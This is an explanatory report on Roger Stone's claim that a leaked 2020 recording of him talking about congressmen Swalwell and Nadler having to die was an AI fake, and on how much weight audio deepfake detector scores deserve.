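# Roger Stone's claim that a leaked recording of him was an AI fake (January 2024)

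## What was published, what Stone said, and what the police did

In January 2024 the news site Mediaite reported that it had a recording of the political operative Roger Stone talking about killing a member of Congress. Mediaite said Stone told a companion at a Florida restaurant in the autumn of 2020 that one of two Democratic congressmen, Eric Swalwell of California or Jerry Nadler of New York, had to die before that year's presidential election. Stone denied saying it, blamed artificial intelligence, and dared the site to post the audio. When it posted a short clip, he called that a fake too. Within days several news outlets reported that the Capitol Police, which protects Congress, was investigating. Nobody has publicly established whether the recording is genuine.

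If Stone is right, he is the victim of a deepfake, meaning audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. If he is wrong, his denial is an attempt to gain what scholars call the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gets by dismissing real evidence as fake. Such dismissals become easier once people know that convincing fakes exist. Early on, the law professor Richard Hasen posted part of Mediaite's report on Election Law Blog and referred readers to the discussion of the liar's dividend in his book *Cheap Speech*.

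### Stone, the prosecutor, the congressmen and the policeman

Stone, born in 1952, has worked for Republican candidates since Richard Nixon's 1972 campaign, where his work included a secret operation against rival candidates. He later co-founded a Washington lobbying firm with Paul Manafort, took on Donald Trump as a client, and advised Trump's presidential campaign until August 2015.

The grudges in the recordings go back to special counsel Robert Mueller's investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. In November 2019 a jury convicted Stone on seven counts: five of making false statements to Congress, one of obstructing an official proceeding and one of witness tampering. Prosecutors recommended seven to nine years in prison. Trump publicly criticised the recommendation, senior Justice Department officials lowered it, and all four prosecutors withdrew, including Aaron Zelinsky,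 a deputy of Mueller's who had led the case against Stone. The judge sentenced Stone to 40 months.

Stone never served his prison sentence. On 10 July 2020, days before Stone was due to report to prison, Trump commuted the sentence, which removed the prison term but not the conviction. Trump granted him a full pardon on 23 December 2020. Some of the 2024 coverage gets this history wrong. The Independent's *Roger Stone was recorded calling for assassination of two senior Democrats*, for instance, says that Stone went to jail and that Congress was preparing in the autumn of 2020 to investigate a pardon, which Trump had not yet granted.

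In July 2020, Nadler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, announced an inquiry into the commutation, promising on Twitter "an aggressive investigation into this brazen corruption". Swalwell sat on the same committee and was among Trump's most vocal critics. The commutation had kept Stone out of prison, but he was still a convicted felon in the weeks before the 2020 election. Mediaite's anonymous source said Stone had been "at war" with Nadler and Swalwell for years.

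The other person in the story is Sal Greco, a New York police officer who worked on the side as Stone's security. Greco was with Stone on 6 January 2021, the day of the Capitol riot. The New York Police Department dismissed him over the association before the recordings surfaced. A department spokesperson confirmed to Mediaite that the dismissal came in August 2022.

### Two recordings, a challenge and a clip

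The restaurant recording was the second of two. In the first week of January 2024, Mediaite published a story about the other, *Roger Stone Recorded Telling Associate to ‘Abduct’ and ‘Punish’ Mueller Investigator*. Mediaite dated that recording to December 2020, when Stone was working to overturn Trump's defeat, and reported that Stone was at his Florida condominium, talking to Greco about Zelinsky. It quoted Stone as saying "You have to abduct him and punish him" and that this would be easy because the prosecutor was "a weakling". A source familiar with the conversations told Mediaite that Stone had a vendetta against Zelinsky.

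Stone, who had already called earlier footage of himself deepfakes, answered by email: "You must have been subjected to another AI generated audio track." Greco texted that he had taken no part in any criminal acts before, during or after 6 January, and that anything else was "political fodder". A representative of Zelinsky declined to comment.

Mediaite ran its first story on the restaurant recording the following week, again quoting audio that the public could not hear. *Roger Stone Spoke With Cop Pal About Assassinating Eric Swalwell* places the conversation at Caffe Europa in Fort Lauderdale, weeks before the election, with Stone sitting across from Greco. It quotes Stone as saying, "It's either Swalwell or Nadler has to die before the election." In the quoted audio, he also repeatedly calls to "go find Swalwell", says that Swalwell and Nadler "need to get the message", and predicts that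 the others would then show how brave they were. The source told Mediaite that Stone meant it.

The story came out on Monday 8 January, though some accounts say 9 January. Livermore Vine, a local news site in Swalwell's home town, gives the 8th in a day-by-day account of events. *Roger Stone (nonfiction)*, a page on the personal wiki Extreme Juxtaposition and a weak source by itself, lists the Mediaite article under the same date. The later date probably comes from the follow-ups. Mediaite's video version, *Roger Stone Caught Plotting Assassination of Prominent Democrats Before 2020 Election* (2024), is dated 9 January, and other sites picked the story up that day.

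Early copies of the key sentence, on Election Law Blog, in The Independent and in the description of Mediaite's video, read "Nadler or Swalwell". Mediaite's current text and the transcript of the clip as CNN later broadcast it read "Swalwell or Nadler". Most likely, somebody at Mediaite typed the names in the wrong order and corrected the text later. Both versions have the same meaning and quote the same recording.

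Stone replied to Mediaite with "Total nonsense", followed by "more AI manipulation". He also complained that Mediaite wanted him to respond to audio it would not let him hear, from a source it would not name. That complaint was reasonable, because he could not check the words against anything. Greco did not deny the conversation. In a text to Mediaite, he called the matter "ancient political fodder".

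Stone gave the Daily Mail a longer answer. Boing Boing's *Roger Stone reported told NYPD cop that Democratic Congressmen has to die* (2024) quotes him asking why Mediaite did not post the audio if it existed, and arguing that any such audio would have to be illegally obtained and also "would have to be an AI generated fraud". These last two claims fit together awkwardly, because an illegally obtained recording is ordinarily a recording of something that happened. The timing matters more for the rest of the dispute. Stone settled on AI as the explanation before the clip was public, reasoning from his certainty that he had never said the words rather than from how the recording sounded.

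Other outlets had not heard the audio either. The Independent told its readers that Mediaite had not made the recording public. The New Republic's *Roger Stone Plotted Assassinating Democrats, Bombshell Report Says* opened with "explosive new audio" that "reveals" a plot, when its readers had only a transcript, an unnamed source and Stone's denial.

On 11 January Stone wrote on X, "I never spoke about assassinating anyone," and "Fake Mediaite can't produce the recording they claim to have." In another post he wrote, "Where is it? Post it !"

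Mediaite posted an excerpt of the recording the next morning in *Here’s The Tape of Roger Stone Discussing Assassination of Democrats*, which also quotes Stone's challenge. Livermore Vine timed the excerpt at 19 seconds. At a brisk speaking pace, that is about long enough for the sixty-odd words Mediaite had quoted, so listeners hear almost nothing of what came before or after. Mediaite said it had "lightly edited" the excerpt to protect its anonymous source, who feared reprisals from Stone, but the article does not describe the edits. Boing Boing's *Roger Stone challenged Mediaite to post fake audio* (2024) is openly hostile to Stone but carefully refers to "a voice that sounds like Stone".

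Stone did not change his position after the clip was published. On Sunday 14 January he wrote on X that it was a "poorly fabricated AI generated fraud", concocted because of his loyalty to Trump, who was about to win the Iowa caucuses. He attached a screenshot from an online audio deepfake detector, which scores how likely a clip is to be AI-generated. It had rated this one as probably fake.

### The investigation

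On Tuesday 16 January, Mediaite reported that the Capitol Police were looking into the remarks. Its article, *Capitol Police Investigating Roger Stone Remarks About Assassinating Members of Congress*, states the police investigation as fact but relies on one unnamed source for the claim that the FBI was helping. Olmsted (2024) covered the news for the Daily Beast that mid-morning in *Capitol Police Probe Roger Stone’s Assassination Threats*.

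CNN's own report, *Law enforcement investigating remarks allegedly made by Roger Stone*, by Cohen and Wilson, cites two people familiar with the investigation who confirmed the Capitol Police inquiry. It attributes the FBI's involvement to "sources" without saying how many. The Capitol Police told CNN that "for safety reasons, the USCP does not discuss potential investigations", and the FBI declined to comment to both CNN and Mediaite.

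Nadler was the only named source to confirm an investigation. On the evening of Wednesday 17 January he said that both agencies were investigating. "We've talked to the Capitol Police and the FBI," he told reporters, according to The Hill's *Nadler says he learned of Roger Stone’s alleged death threat*, though he gave no details. Nadler is a possible target of the threat and an old opponent of Stone's, so he is hardly a neutral witness to the recording, but he was well placed to know whether investigators had been in touch with him.

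Nadler also said that he had first learned of the remarks a few days earlier, from Mediaite's story. CNN's sources differed slightly, saying that Mediaite had brought the recording to both congressmen's attention. It may have done so when it asked them for comment. In both accounts, neither man knew of any such threat in 2020. Greco had hardened his tone a little, and dismissed the story on X as "nothing more than clickbait political fodder".

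The investigation does not show whether the audio was authentic, because police have to look into a reported threat against a lawmaker before they know whether anybody made it. On 17 January, CNN's morning programme played the clip that Mediaite had edited and posted (CNN, 2024). The anchor told viewers that the network had not independently verified the clip's authenticity, and Cohen and Wilson noted in their article that CNN had not obtained the recording for itself.

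In a statement on Tuesday, January 16, Swalwell said that "Stone put a hit out on me" and asked both parties to condemn the threat. (The Hill dates the statement to Wednesday, but Olmsted was already quoting it on Tuesday morning.) On Thursday the 18th, he was asked whether he wanted Stone prosecuted and answered "Yes, I absolutely do", according to Scripps News' *Rep. Swalwell wants Roger Stone prosecuted for death threat recording*. He argued that the threat was meant to silence Trump's critics as well as to bring about a particular act.

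Stone's lawyer, David Schoen, replied through the same outlet. He repeated that the audio was AI-generated and said that two experts had examined it. He also said he was sure that "if he [Stone] said it, that he didn't mean literally those words". Lawyers often argue in the alternative, and Schoen conceded nothing by doing so. But Stone's position was that the conversation never happened, whereas Schoen's fallback would apply to a real conversation in which Stone was venting.

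That second question would matter to a prosecutor, as another case from the same month suggests. On 3 January 2024 the Justice Department announced a charge against a Florida man over five voicemail messages left at a congressional office about two weeks earlier, on 19 December. The messages threatened to kill a member of Congress and the member's children, and Swalwell confirmed that he was the target. Those threats were recent and went straight to the victim's office. The restaurant recording, if it is real, captures a remark to a friend that was more than three years old when it came out and that neither congressman had heard. Investigators would have had to establish that Stone said the words before considering what he meant by them.

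It is unknown whether they got that far. No charge against Stone over either recording has become public, nor has a decision not to charge him, an announcement that the investigation had closed, or a lawsuit by Stone against Mediaite. The police and the FBI have published no finding about the audio. Little can be inferred from their silence, because they would not acknowledge the investigation when it began and so had no reason to announce its outcome.

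## The case that the recording is genuine

Nobody has published a forensic report supporting the restaurant recording, so the case that it is genuine is circumstantial. Mediaite said where the conversation took place, roughly when, and who was listening, and it posted audio after Stone challenged it to. The listener, Sal Greco, did not tell Mediaite that the conversation was invented. A Danish film crew recorded Stone talking in much the same way within a few months of the alleged dinner. Stone called that footage fake too, but its makers stood by it. In 2020 he had also denied making a racial remark that listeners heard during his radio interview. His lawyer had an answer ready in case the words about Swalwell and Nadler turned out to be Stone's.

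### Mediaite's source

Mediaite's account is more credible because it names Caffe Europa and Greco, details that other people can check and that Stone and Greco could contradict. In The Western Journal's *Roger Stone Responds to Mediaite Clip, Says It Was AI-Generated* (2024), Stone replied that he is "known to frequent" the restaurant, which implies that anyone inventing a scene could have picked it. He also reasonably asked how anybody knew Greco was there, since nobody in the clip says his name. Listeners cannot identify the place, the period or the second speaker from 19 seconds of audio, so they have to trust Mediaite and its source for all three. Mediaite did not name a day either, so nobody can check where the two men were that evening.

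The source told Mediaite that any claim that the recording was AI or "recently created" would be false. The recording's age matters because a convincing voice clone, meaning synthetic speech from a model given samples of a person's voice, was much harder to make in 2020 than in 2024. But Mediaite released neither the original file nor its metadata, which is information a device stores about when and how it made a file. In its articles on the recording, Mediaite does not say who made it, how the source got it, or what the site did to check it.

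The source is also anonymous and plainly hostile to Stone. Neither fact proves the source lied, since someone alarmed by Stone's talk would have a motive to record it, and fear of him is a decent reason to stay anonymous. But readers cannot judge whether an unnamed person was in a position to know.

Mediaite's decision to publish is stronger evidence. It let everyone who knows Stone's voice hear the audio, and it put the site at risk of a lawsuit. Stone told The Western Journal that he was considering suing but that the bar was very high. It is high, because under the Supreme Court's *New York Times v. Sullivan* decision a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A site that honestly believed its source therefore ran a modest risk. Posting the clip is good evidence that Mediaite believed it was genuine, but much weaker evidence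 that it was genuine.

Wide coverage of the recording added no confirmation that it was genuine. Mediaite's *‘Stunning and Disturbing’* describes an MSNBC exchange in which the host, Joy Reid, treated the recording as real, while her guest, the lawyer George Conway, added "if this is real". Cohen and Wilson noted that CNN had not independently obtained the recording. No outlet is known to have worked from anything except Mediaite's copy.

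### Greco's two replies

If the recording is what Mediaite says it is, Greco heard the words from across the table. In a text to Mediaite about the Zelinsky recording, he denied any part in criminal acts and dismissed the rest as "political fodder". Mediaite reported that his text about the restaurant read, "I don't think your reader is interested in ancient political fodder."

Greco's Zelinsky reply answers a question about his own conduct and leaves open whether Stone said the words. His restaurant reply is more suggestive, because "ancient" is a natural way to describe a real conversation from years ago. Greco was a serving police officer in 2020. If a news site had falsely placed him at a dinner where a friend talked of killing a congressman, he would have had good reason to deny it, and a denial would also have helped Stone. He didn't address Stone's claim about AI in either reply.

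Greco's not denying the story is still much weaker evidence than a confirmation would be. To confirm it, he would have had to state that he was there and heard Stone make the remarks. That would be a second witness's testimony, which other evidence could disprove. In his actual replies, he asserted nothing about the conversation. He might have sent the same texts if the clip were genuine, if he had forgotten a dinner from three years earlier, or if a lawyer had told him to avoid specifics. He wrote the restaurant text before Mediaite posted the clip, so he may not have heard the voice, and "ancient" may only reflect the date Mediaite had given him. He had also kept quiet in 2022, when his lawyer declined to comment as The Washington Post was reporting on Greco's movements with Stone on the eve of the Capitol riot. His replies make a real conversation only somewhat more likely.

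### The documentary footage

The Danish director Christoffer Guldbrandsen and the cinematographer Frederik Marbell followed Stone, with his agreement, on and off for about three years for their 2023 documentary, *A Storm Foretold*. Marbell said in Nordisk Film & TV Fond's *A Storm Foretold creators on Trump ally Roger Stone* that they ended up with 170 hours of material. The day before the 2020 election, they filmed Stone saying, "Fuck the voting, let's get right to the violence," and, about left-wing activists, "Shoot to kill."

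A less famous passage is closer to the restaurant recording. Washington Post reporters watched more than 20 hours of the footage for an article reprinted as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New documentary footage shows Roger Stone working behind the scenes* (2022). On the day Joe Biden took office in January 2021, Stone was furious with Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner, whom he blamed for the failure of his plan for a new round of pardons. Wearing the crew's microphone, he told an aide that Kushner needed a beating and should be told, "This time we're just beating you. Next time we're killing you." The aide, who knew the crew was nearby, urged him to say he was joking. Stone replied, "It's not a joke." Later that day he said Kushner needed to be "punished in the most brutal possible way". In Mediaite's recordings, too, Stone picks out a named enemy, wants him punished, and treats violence as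 a way of sending a message.

Stone began disputing the footage before the public had seen most of it. In March 2022 he suggested to the Post that the clips could be "deep fakes" and claimed they included words he had never said, but gave no example. That September CNN obtained several clips, and Cohen, Lybrand and Grigsby, in *‘Let’s get right to the violence’*, quoted his statement that someone had "manipulated and selectively edited" them. In the same statement Stone said the material "clearly shows" that he had advocated lawful options, which is odd if he considered the footage inauthentic. On Telegram he called the clips "fraudulent deep fake videos", according to The Daily Beast's *Roger Stone Claims Video of Him Calling for Violence*.

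Nightingale, in *Roger Stone SLAMS J6 committee for 'categorically false' statements*, reported Stone's reasons for calling the violence clip fabricated, which he gave in October 2022 after a hearing of the House committee investigating the Capitol riot. Stone pointed out that everyone in the clip wore a mask and that its sound exactly matched audio CNN had already released. Masks stop viewers from checking the words against the speaker's lips, but they are not evidence that anyone changed the words. Two copies of the same recording would be expected to have matching sound. Stone said he would bring a $25 million defamation suit against the filmmakers and prove the fabrication in court. It is unclear whether he filed it.

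Two days after the hearing, Stone called another clip fake, apparently because his phone sometimes hid his mouth. Guldbrandsen replied in HuffPost's *Roger Stone Calls Video Of Him 'Fake'* (2022) that all the documentary footage is authentic.

The filmmakers have a much stronger case than Stone. They put their names to the footage, could say when and where they shot it, and had hours of other material from the same days. Committee investigators travelled to Denmark to review it. Stone may even have admitted saying the words about violence, since uPolitics reports that he later told the Post he was "of course only kidding". None of these kinds of evidence is available for the restaurant recording.

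The footage shows that Stone has talked this way, but it doesn't prove that the voice in Mediaite's clip is his. The Kushner remarks had been in print for almost two years by January 2024, so anyone scripting a fake could have imitated them. Guldbrandsen also gave a reason not to take such talk literally. He told Nordisk Film & TV Fond that Stone said "I want to kill you" to many people, and that the crew had to translate it into "I'm very upset". So even if Stone said the words about Swalwell and Nadler, he may not have planned to harm either of them.

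### The Mo'Kelly interview

Stone had disowned a recording before the documentary. On 18 July 2020, eight days after Trump commuted his sentence, he gave a telephone interview to Morris O'Kelly, a Black radio host who broadcasts as Mo'Kelly on KFI AM 640 in Los Angeles. O'Kelly suggested that Stone owed the commutation to more than luck. After a pause, a muffled voice said, "I don't really feel like arguing with this Negro." CBS News' *Roger Stone under fire for using racial slur in radio interview* attributes the words to "a man who sounds like Stone".

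O'Kelly asked Stone to repeat the remark. Local 10 (2020) described something like a sigh on a line that stayed open. After about 40 seconds, Stone spoke again as if the call had dropped. O'Kelly put the remark to him, and Stone said, "I did not. You're out of your mind." The interview continued for another 17 minutes.

Over the next two days Stone offered several explanations. He said in a statement that some of the audio was garbled, that another programme had bled into it and that his sound had been cut off. He told a BuzzFeed News reporter that O'Kelly's studio engineer had used the word (*Roger Stone Called A Black Radio Host A Racial Slur*). A further statement, quoted by HuffPost, called the whole thing a "fabricated claim" to boost ratings. On the Monday a crew from the Florida station WSVN played him the clip outside his house. He said the voice was not his, that somebody had spliced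 the audio, and that two people were preparing a report to prove it. The engineer and splicing explanations are hard to reconcile, because nobody would have needed to splice in a word the engineer said during the call.

*Forensic Examination of the Mo Kelly / Roger Stone Audio*, a report published by Audiofacts in Stone's defence, includes a statement by Eric Taush, a sound engineer and founding partner of Editech Studios. Taush reviewed the show's audio on 28 July and concluded that someone had doctored it. Using software that displays the frequencies in a sound, he found that the level of background noise fluctuated where, in his view, someone had altered the voice. He also said that Stone's feed had dropped at least twice, that Stone's phone was not connected at the moment of the remark, and that somebody appeared to have added the remark in post-production. According to the document,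 the station had recorded the segment two days before it aired.

Taush's conclusion depends heavily on that last claim, because nobody can add a remark to a live broadcast in post-production. KFI AM 640's *Roger Stone Melts Down on The Mo'Kelly Show* (2020) reports that Stone joined the programme on the Saturday evening, and a New York Times report reprinted by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution describes the show as live. Even if the station recorded the interview in advance, O'Kelly challenges Stone about the remark during the conversation and Stone denies it, so they were arguing about it before anyone could have edited the recording. A bad connection could explain the noise, since Stone himself said the line kept cutting out.

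Before Taush did his analysis, O'Kelly told the Times that the word was "unmistakable". In *Roger Stone Returns to The Mo’Kelly Show and Bedlam Ensues*, he wrote that "the audio is, what it is" and left listeners to draw their own conclusions. In a radio item that O'Kelly (2020) reposted on 23 July, he said that Stone "blames, he attacks, he deflects". Stone had also admitted in 2016 to applying the word to the Black commentator Roland Martin, in what he called "a two-martini tweet". No independent examination of the radio audio has become public, but the evidence favours O'Kelly.

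Stone blamed splicing in 2020, deepfakes in 2022 and AI in 2024. This history matters because a denial is evidence of fakery only if the person is less likely to deny a genuine recording than a fake one. Suppose someone denies every fake and one in ten genuine recordings. Their denial is ten times as likely if the recording is fake, which makes it strong evidence. If they denied nine in ten genuine recordings, it would be only about 1.1 times as likely, which makes it almost no evidence. These numbers are illustrative, and Stone does not deny everything. He acknowledged the tweet, and he defended as free speech his filmed advice that Trump should claim victory. Still, his record is closer to the second case than the first.

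Stone's denial would be evidence that the recording is genuine only if he denied genuine recordings more often than fakes. If his denials are uninformative, this one doesn't affect how likely the recording is to be real. His reputation could even attract a forger, who would want a target whom few people would believe.

### Schoen's fallback

Stone's lawyer, David Schoen, told Scripps News that AI had generated the clip, then argued as a fallback that if Stone did say the words, he did not mean them literally. The fallback does not admit that Stone said them, just as a defendant who says "I wasn't there, and if I was, I acted in self-defence" does not admit to having been there.

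Schoen also gave no sign that he knew what happened that evening, and a lawyer would prepare the same fallback argument for a truthful client. His remark is therefore almost worthless as evidence that the clip is genuine.

Schoen said that Stone does not speak that way and has "zero history of violence". The Danish crew recorded Stone speaking that way about Kushner, which contradicts the first claim. The footage does not contradict the second claim, which is about what Stone has done.

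## The case that the recording is an AI fake, and what detection software can show

Stone made his fullest case in an interview with The Western Journal on 18 January 2024, six days after Mediaite posted the clip. Besides questioning the anonymous source and Greco's presence, he said Mediaite's reporter had contradicted herself about whether the audio was edited. He also said the clip had "very, very substantial background noise", which a forger could use to hide flaws in a synthetic voice, and that professional analysis had shown the clip was AI-generated.

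Most of these are reasons to doubt Mediaite rather than evidence of AI. Only the analysis bears directly on whether AI generated the voice. As far as the public record shows, it consisted of a score from a detection website and a music producer's opinion.

### What a forger would have needed

Stone had blamed AI when Mediaite read him a transcript, before he could hear the clip, because he was certain he had never said such things. If he never said the words, the clip is not a faithful recording of him. But that wouldn't prove AI made it, because an impressionist could have imitated him, or an editor could have spliced together things he really said. Anyone else who uses this argument must also first accept his denial, which is the point in dispute.

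Stone could have made the better argument that a fake would not have to date from 2020, when voice cloning was poor. DW Innovation's *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test* quotes Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying he would not have worried much about deepfakes of politicians in 2021 or 2022, because "we had not gotten the voice yet". But only Mediaite and its source date the audio to 2020. A forger in January 2024 could have written lines about the 2020 election and claimed the recording was old.

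By January 2024, faking a voice could be quick and cheap. That month, voters in New Hampshire received a robocall in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The magician who made the voice said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1, according to *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing* (Tuquero, 2024), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Stone has given interviews for decades, so a forger would have had plenty of voice samples.

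A forger could also have started with a spoken performance instead of a typed script. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, told Tuquero about voice conversion, in which software makes one person's speech sound like someone else's while keeping the emotion and breathing of the original. Somebody could have acted out an angry speech over dinner, converted it to Stone's voice and added restaurant noise.

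All this makes a fake feasible, which removes one objection to Stone's account. But it is not evidence that anyone made one, since a forger could have faked the voice of almost any public figure who has hours of recorded speech.

### The editing and the music producer

Stone complained that Mediaite's reporter, Diana Falzone, had contradicted herself about whether the audio was edited. He said that she called it "lightly edited" in a video and later wrote on Twitter, "It's not edited." Mediaite attributes the first phrase to Falzone. No post containing the second has surfaced, and Stone gave no date for it in the interview. If she did write it, she may have meant that nobody had changed Stone's words, but it would still be a careless description of an edited clip.

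A more substantial problem with the editing, which Stone did not raise, is that the published versions of the quotation put the sentences in different orders. The transcript that Mediaite printed before it released any audio, and again alongside the clip, has the line "Let's go find Swalwell and get this over with" near the end. Mediaite's later article about the MSNBC discussion opens the quotation with a version of that line. Livermore Vine, quoting the clip, also puts it before the words about Swalwell or Nadler having to die.

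Loose transcription could explain the difference. Mediaite could also have cut and rearranged parts of a longer recording in which Stone repeated himself, which would be more than most people would call light editing. The discrepancy affects how much anyone can infer from how the clip sounds, but it doesn't affect whether the threat is there, because the line about one of the two congressmen having to die appears in every version.

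The Western Journal supports Stone's claim by citing Hitesh Ceon, a music producer and sound technician with long experience of recording, editing and tuning vocals. Ceon said that something about the "tonal flow" struck him as unnatural, especially just after the words "how brave the rest of them are".

Mediaite's printed transcript has another "It's time to do it" at exactly that point, but the version in its MSNBC article goes straight on to Swalwell and Nadler. If Mediaite made a cut there, the join between two pieces of genuine speech could make the tone jump. Ceon may well have heard something real but explained it wrongly. Checking this would require comparing the clip with the unedited file, which Mediaite has not released.

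Ceon also said that the noise and low sound quality were useful for masking obvious flaws in an AI voice. That is true, and forgers probably do use noise this way. A fake recording of Vice President JD Vance criticising Elon Musk circulated in 2025, and 404 Media's *Viral Audio of JD Vance Badmouthing Elon Musk Is Fake* quotes an assessment that the recording's maker had likely added noise and reverberation to disguise the quality of the deepfake. But a phone hidden at a restaurant table would also pick up noise, so the noise makes a fake harder to rule out but not more likely.

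People are unreliable at detecting AI voices by ear. The programme notes for the podcast episode *Why audio deepfakes are so hard to spot* (2026) cite 2025 research by Farid in which people identified an AI voice as AI only 60% of the time. A professional such as Ceon may do better, but no test of his accuracy at this task is public.

Stone called the evidence he had posted online "two forensic examinations", and his lawyer, Schoen, spoke of "two experts". They probably meant the detector score and Ceon's opinion, the only two analyses The Western Journal describes. Neither is a forensic report whose method another examiner could repeat. No independent forensic analysis of the restaurant recording has become public.

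### How a detector arrives at a score

The score came from AI Voice Detector, a website where people can upload audio. It rated the clip 92.63% AI and 7.37% human. On 13 January, the day before Stone posted the result, the company confirmed it on X. The company said somebody had included background music and noise to get past "the other AI Detectors", and wrote "Nice Try!" It did not name the other detectors or report their results. It was also advertising its product, so its confidence is little evidence beyond the score itself.

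To build a detector, developers collect real and synthetic recordings, turn each into a series of numbers, and train a model to separate the two groups. The model may pick up differences that people cannot hear. NBC News' *Why AI-generated audio is so hard to detect* mentions missing frequencies, the way a speaker seems to breathe, and how much the pitch rises and falls. The security company Pindrop also works out what kind of vocal tract could have produced a sound. A Pindrop executive said in NPR's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio* (April 2024) that one fraudster's synthetic voice would have required a human with a seven-foot neck.

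The model gives each new clip a number based on how closely the clip resembles the synthetic examples rather than the real ones. This number is not the probability that the clip is fake, but Schoen understandably read it that way, telling Scripps News that there was "a 92% chance or higher that it's AI-generated".

A score of 92% means a 92% chance that a clip is fake only if about 92 in every 100 clips with that score are fake. That depends partly on how common fakes are among the clips people submit. If one website receives mostly fakes and another receives mostly genuine recordings, a clip given the same score by the same software is more likely to be fake on the first website. The score also doesn't include evidence outside the audio, such as Greco's replies to Mediaite or Stone's history of denials.

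A detector's result also depends on its training examples. Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) cites a 2023 review of research on audio detectors, which found that their performance "drops sharply" on real-life material unlike the data used to develop them. A detector can do very well in its developer's tests and still fail on a restaurant conversation. The software reported its output of 92.63% to two decimal places, but that precision doesn't measure how often such an output is right.

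### How much the score should change anyone's mind

NPR tested AI Voice Detector about three months after Stone posted the tool's result. NPR's journalists prepared 84 clips, each five to eight seconds long. About half came from real radio stories by three NPR reporters. The rest were clones of the same reporters saying the same words. NPR made the clones with a commercial voice generator, using four 30-second samples of each reporter.

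The company's chief executive, Abdellah Azzouzi, told NPR that a score of 60% or more counted as AI. By that rule, the tool got 20 of the 84 clips wrong. After the interview, the company changed its website to say that scores of 80% or more meant "highly likely to be generated by AI", scores below 20% meant highly likely to be real, and everything between was inconclusive. Under the new thresholds, the tool got five clips wrong but gave no verdict on 32. The company also removed its claim to be more than 90% accurate and did not answer NPR's questions about why it changed the thresholds.

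Stone's 92.63% counts as AI under either rule. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a rough idea of how much weight to give that verdict. It multiplies the prior odds that the clip is fake by how many times more often the tool labels a fake clip "fake" than it does a genuine one.

This calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that the tool makes errors equally often on real and synthetic clips. The tool got 64 of 84 clips right, so on that assumption it would label about 76% of fakes and 24% of genuine clips "fake". A "fake" verdict therefore multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 64/20, or 3.2. If someone first thought there was a 10% chance that the clip was fake, the verdict would raise the odds from 1 to 9 to 3.2 to 9, or a probability of about 26%.

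The stricter rule is fairer to Stone because his score was well above 80%. The tool reached a verdict on 52 clips and got 47 of them right. If inconclusive results were also equally common for real and synthetic clips, the factor is 47/5, or 9.4, and the same person ends up at about 51%.

| Belief that the clip is fake before the verdict | After it, with 64 of 84 right | After it, with 47 of 52 right |
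|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 51% |
| 25% | 52% | 76% |
| 50% | 76% | 90% |

The score is therefore some evidence for Stone's claim. Someone who started undecided could end up fairly confident that the clip is fake, but only someone who already had substantial doubts about it would reach anything close to Schoen's 92%.

The assumption of equal errors greatly affects the result, and NPR gave only the total number of mistakes for this tool. If all 20 were genuine clips labelled fake, a "fake" verdict would multiply the odds by only about 2.1, raising the 10% to 19%. If all 20 were missed fakes, the tool would have raised no false alarms in the test, and its verdict on Stone's clip would be much stronger evidence than the table suggests.

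It also matters whether anybody tried other detectors first. Suppose three tools each wrongly label 24% of genuine clips as fake, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one will label a particular genuine clip fake is then about 56%. There is no evidence that Stone tried several and picked the best result, but he was free to choose what he posted. A favourable score from an interested party is weaker evidence than the same score from someone who had committed to publishing the result either way.

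### Noise, and the fake Biden call

The genuine clips NPR tested were excerpts from radio stories, which are usually much cleaner than a recording made across a restaurant table, so the error rates NPR found may not apply to Stone's clip. NPR warned that accuracy can drop when audio is degraded or noisy. UStack's *AI Voice Detector*, a software directory entry and a weak source, reports that the tool's website recommends clean audio and says background noise can affect detection.

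The Biden robocall shows how badly noise may mislead a detector. In March 2024, after the robocall's maker had confirmed that it was AI-generated, Tuquero ran a copy from the New Hampshire attorney general's office through four free tools. The maker had used technology from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, but ElevenLabs' tool for recognising its own output gave a 2% probability that the audio came from the company. Bloomberg's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reports the same result from January.

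Another tool, AI or Not, rated the robocall "likely human", which its chief executive blamed on noise in the sample. A third tool returned only error messages. DeepFake-O-Meter, which Lyu's laboratory developed, did best, giving a 69.7% likelihood that the robocall was AI-generated. Pindrop got 84% from the same ElevenLabs tool that gave Tuquero 2%, possibly because Pindrop used a different copy of the file. Lyu explained that compressing an audio file can destroy the traces detectors rely on.

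In these tests a fake passed as human. If Stone's clip is genuine, the detector made the opposite error and labeled real speech as fake. The tests therefore help his case a little, because if noise mostly hides the signs of AI, a high score on a noisy clip is stronger evidence of a fake than the same score on a clean one. But noise could also lead a detector to label real speech as fake, by making it unlike the clean recordings in the training data. The error rate that matters most here is how often AI Voice Detector labels genuine restaurant conversations as fake, and nobody has published a test of that.

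Pindrop, the best performer in NPR's test with only three clips wrong, later misjudged a disputed recording. In January 2024 a clip circulated in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The principal denied making them. Sood, Pindrop's chief product officer, wrote that the company's analysis showed the audio had been doctored but was not AI-generated. Columbia Journalism Review recounts that the authorities concluded a disgruntled employee had made it with voice cloning. The police had used two forensic experts and consultants from the FBI. The principal's denial was true, so people should not treat a public figure's claim that a recording is an AI fake as an admission of guilt.

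### Newer detectors

Detection has improved since then, though unevenly. In August 2025 DW Innovation tried three free tools on ten samples of real, synthetic and mixed audio. Hiya got four right, three wrong and three inconclusive. Deepfake Total got seven right and one wrong. DeepFake-O-Meter offered six models, whose estimates for the same clip sometimes ranged from 0.1% to 99%, so a user could sometimes get the answer they wanted by switching models.

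Larger tests in 2026 gave better results for audio. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports mixed results from more than a dozen tools across different kinds of media. Its passage on audio, which Oman Observer reprinted, reports that seven detectors and chatbots could identify fake audio. The best two, Sensity and Resemble.ai, did so with high confidence even after the audio was heavily altered. The tools also recognised the real voices in the test, which matters in a dispute like Stone's because a false alarm could discredit a genuine recording.

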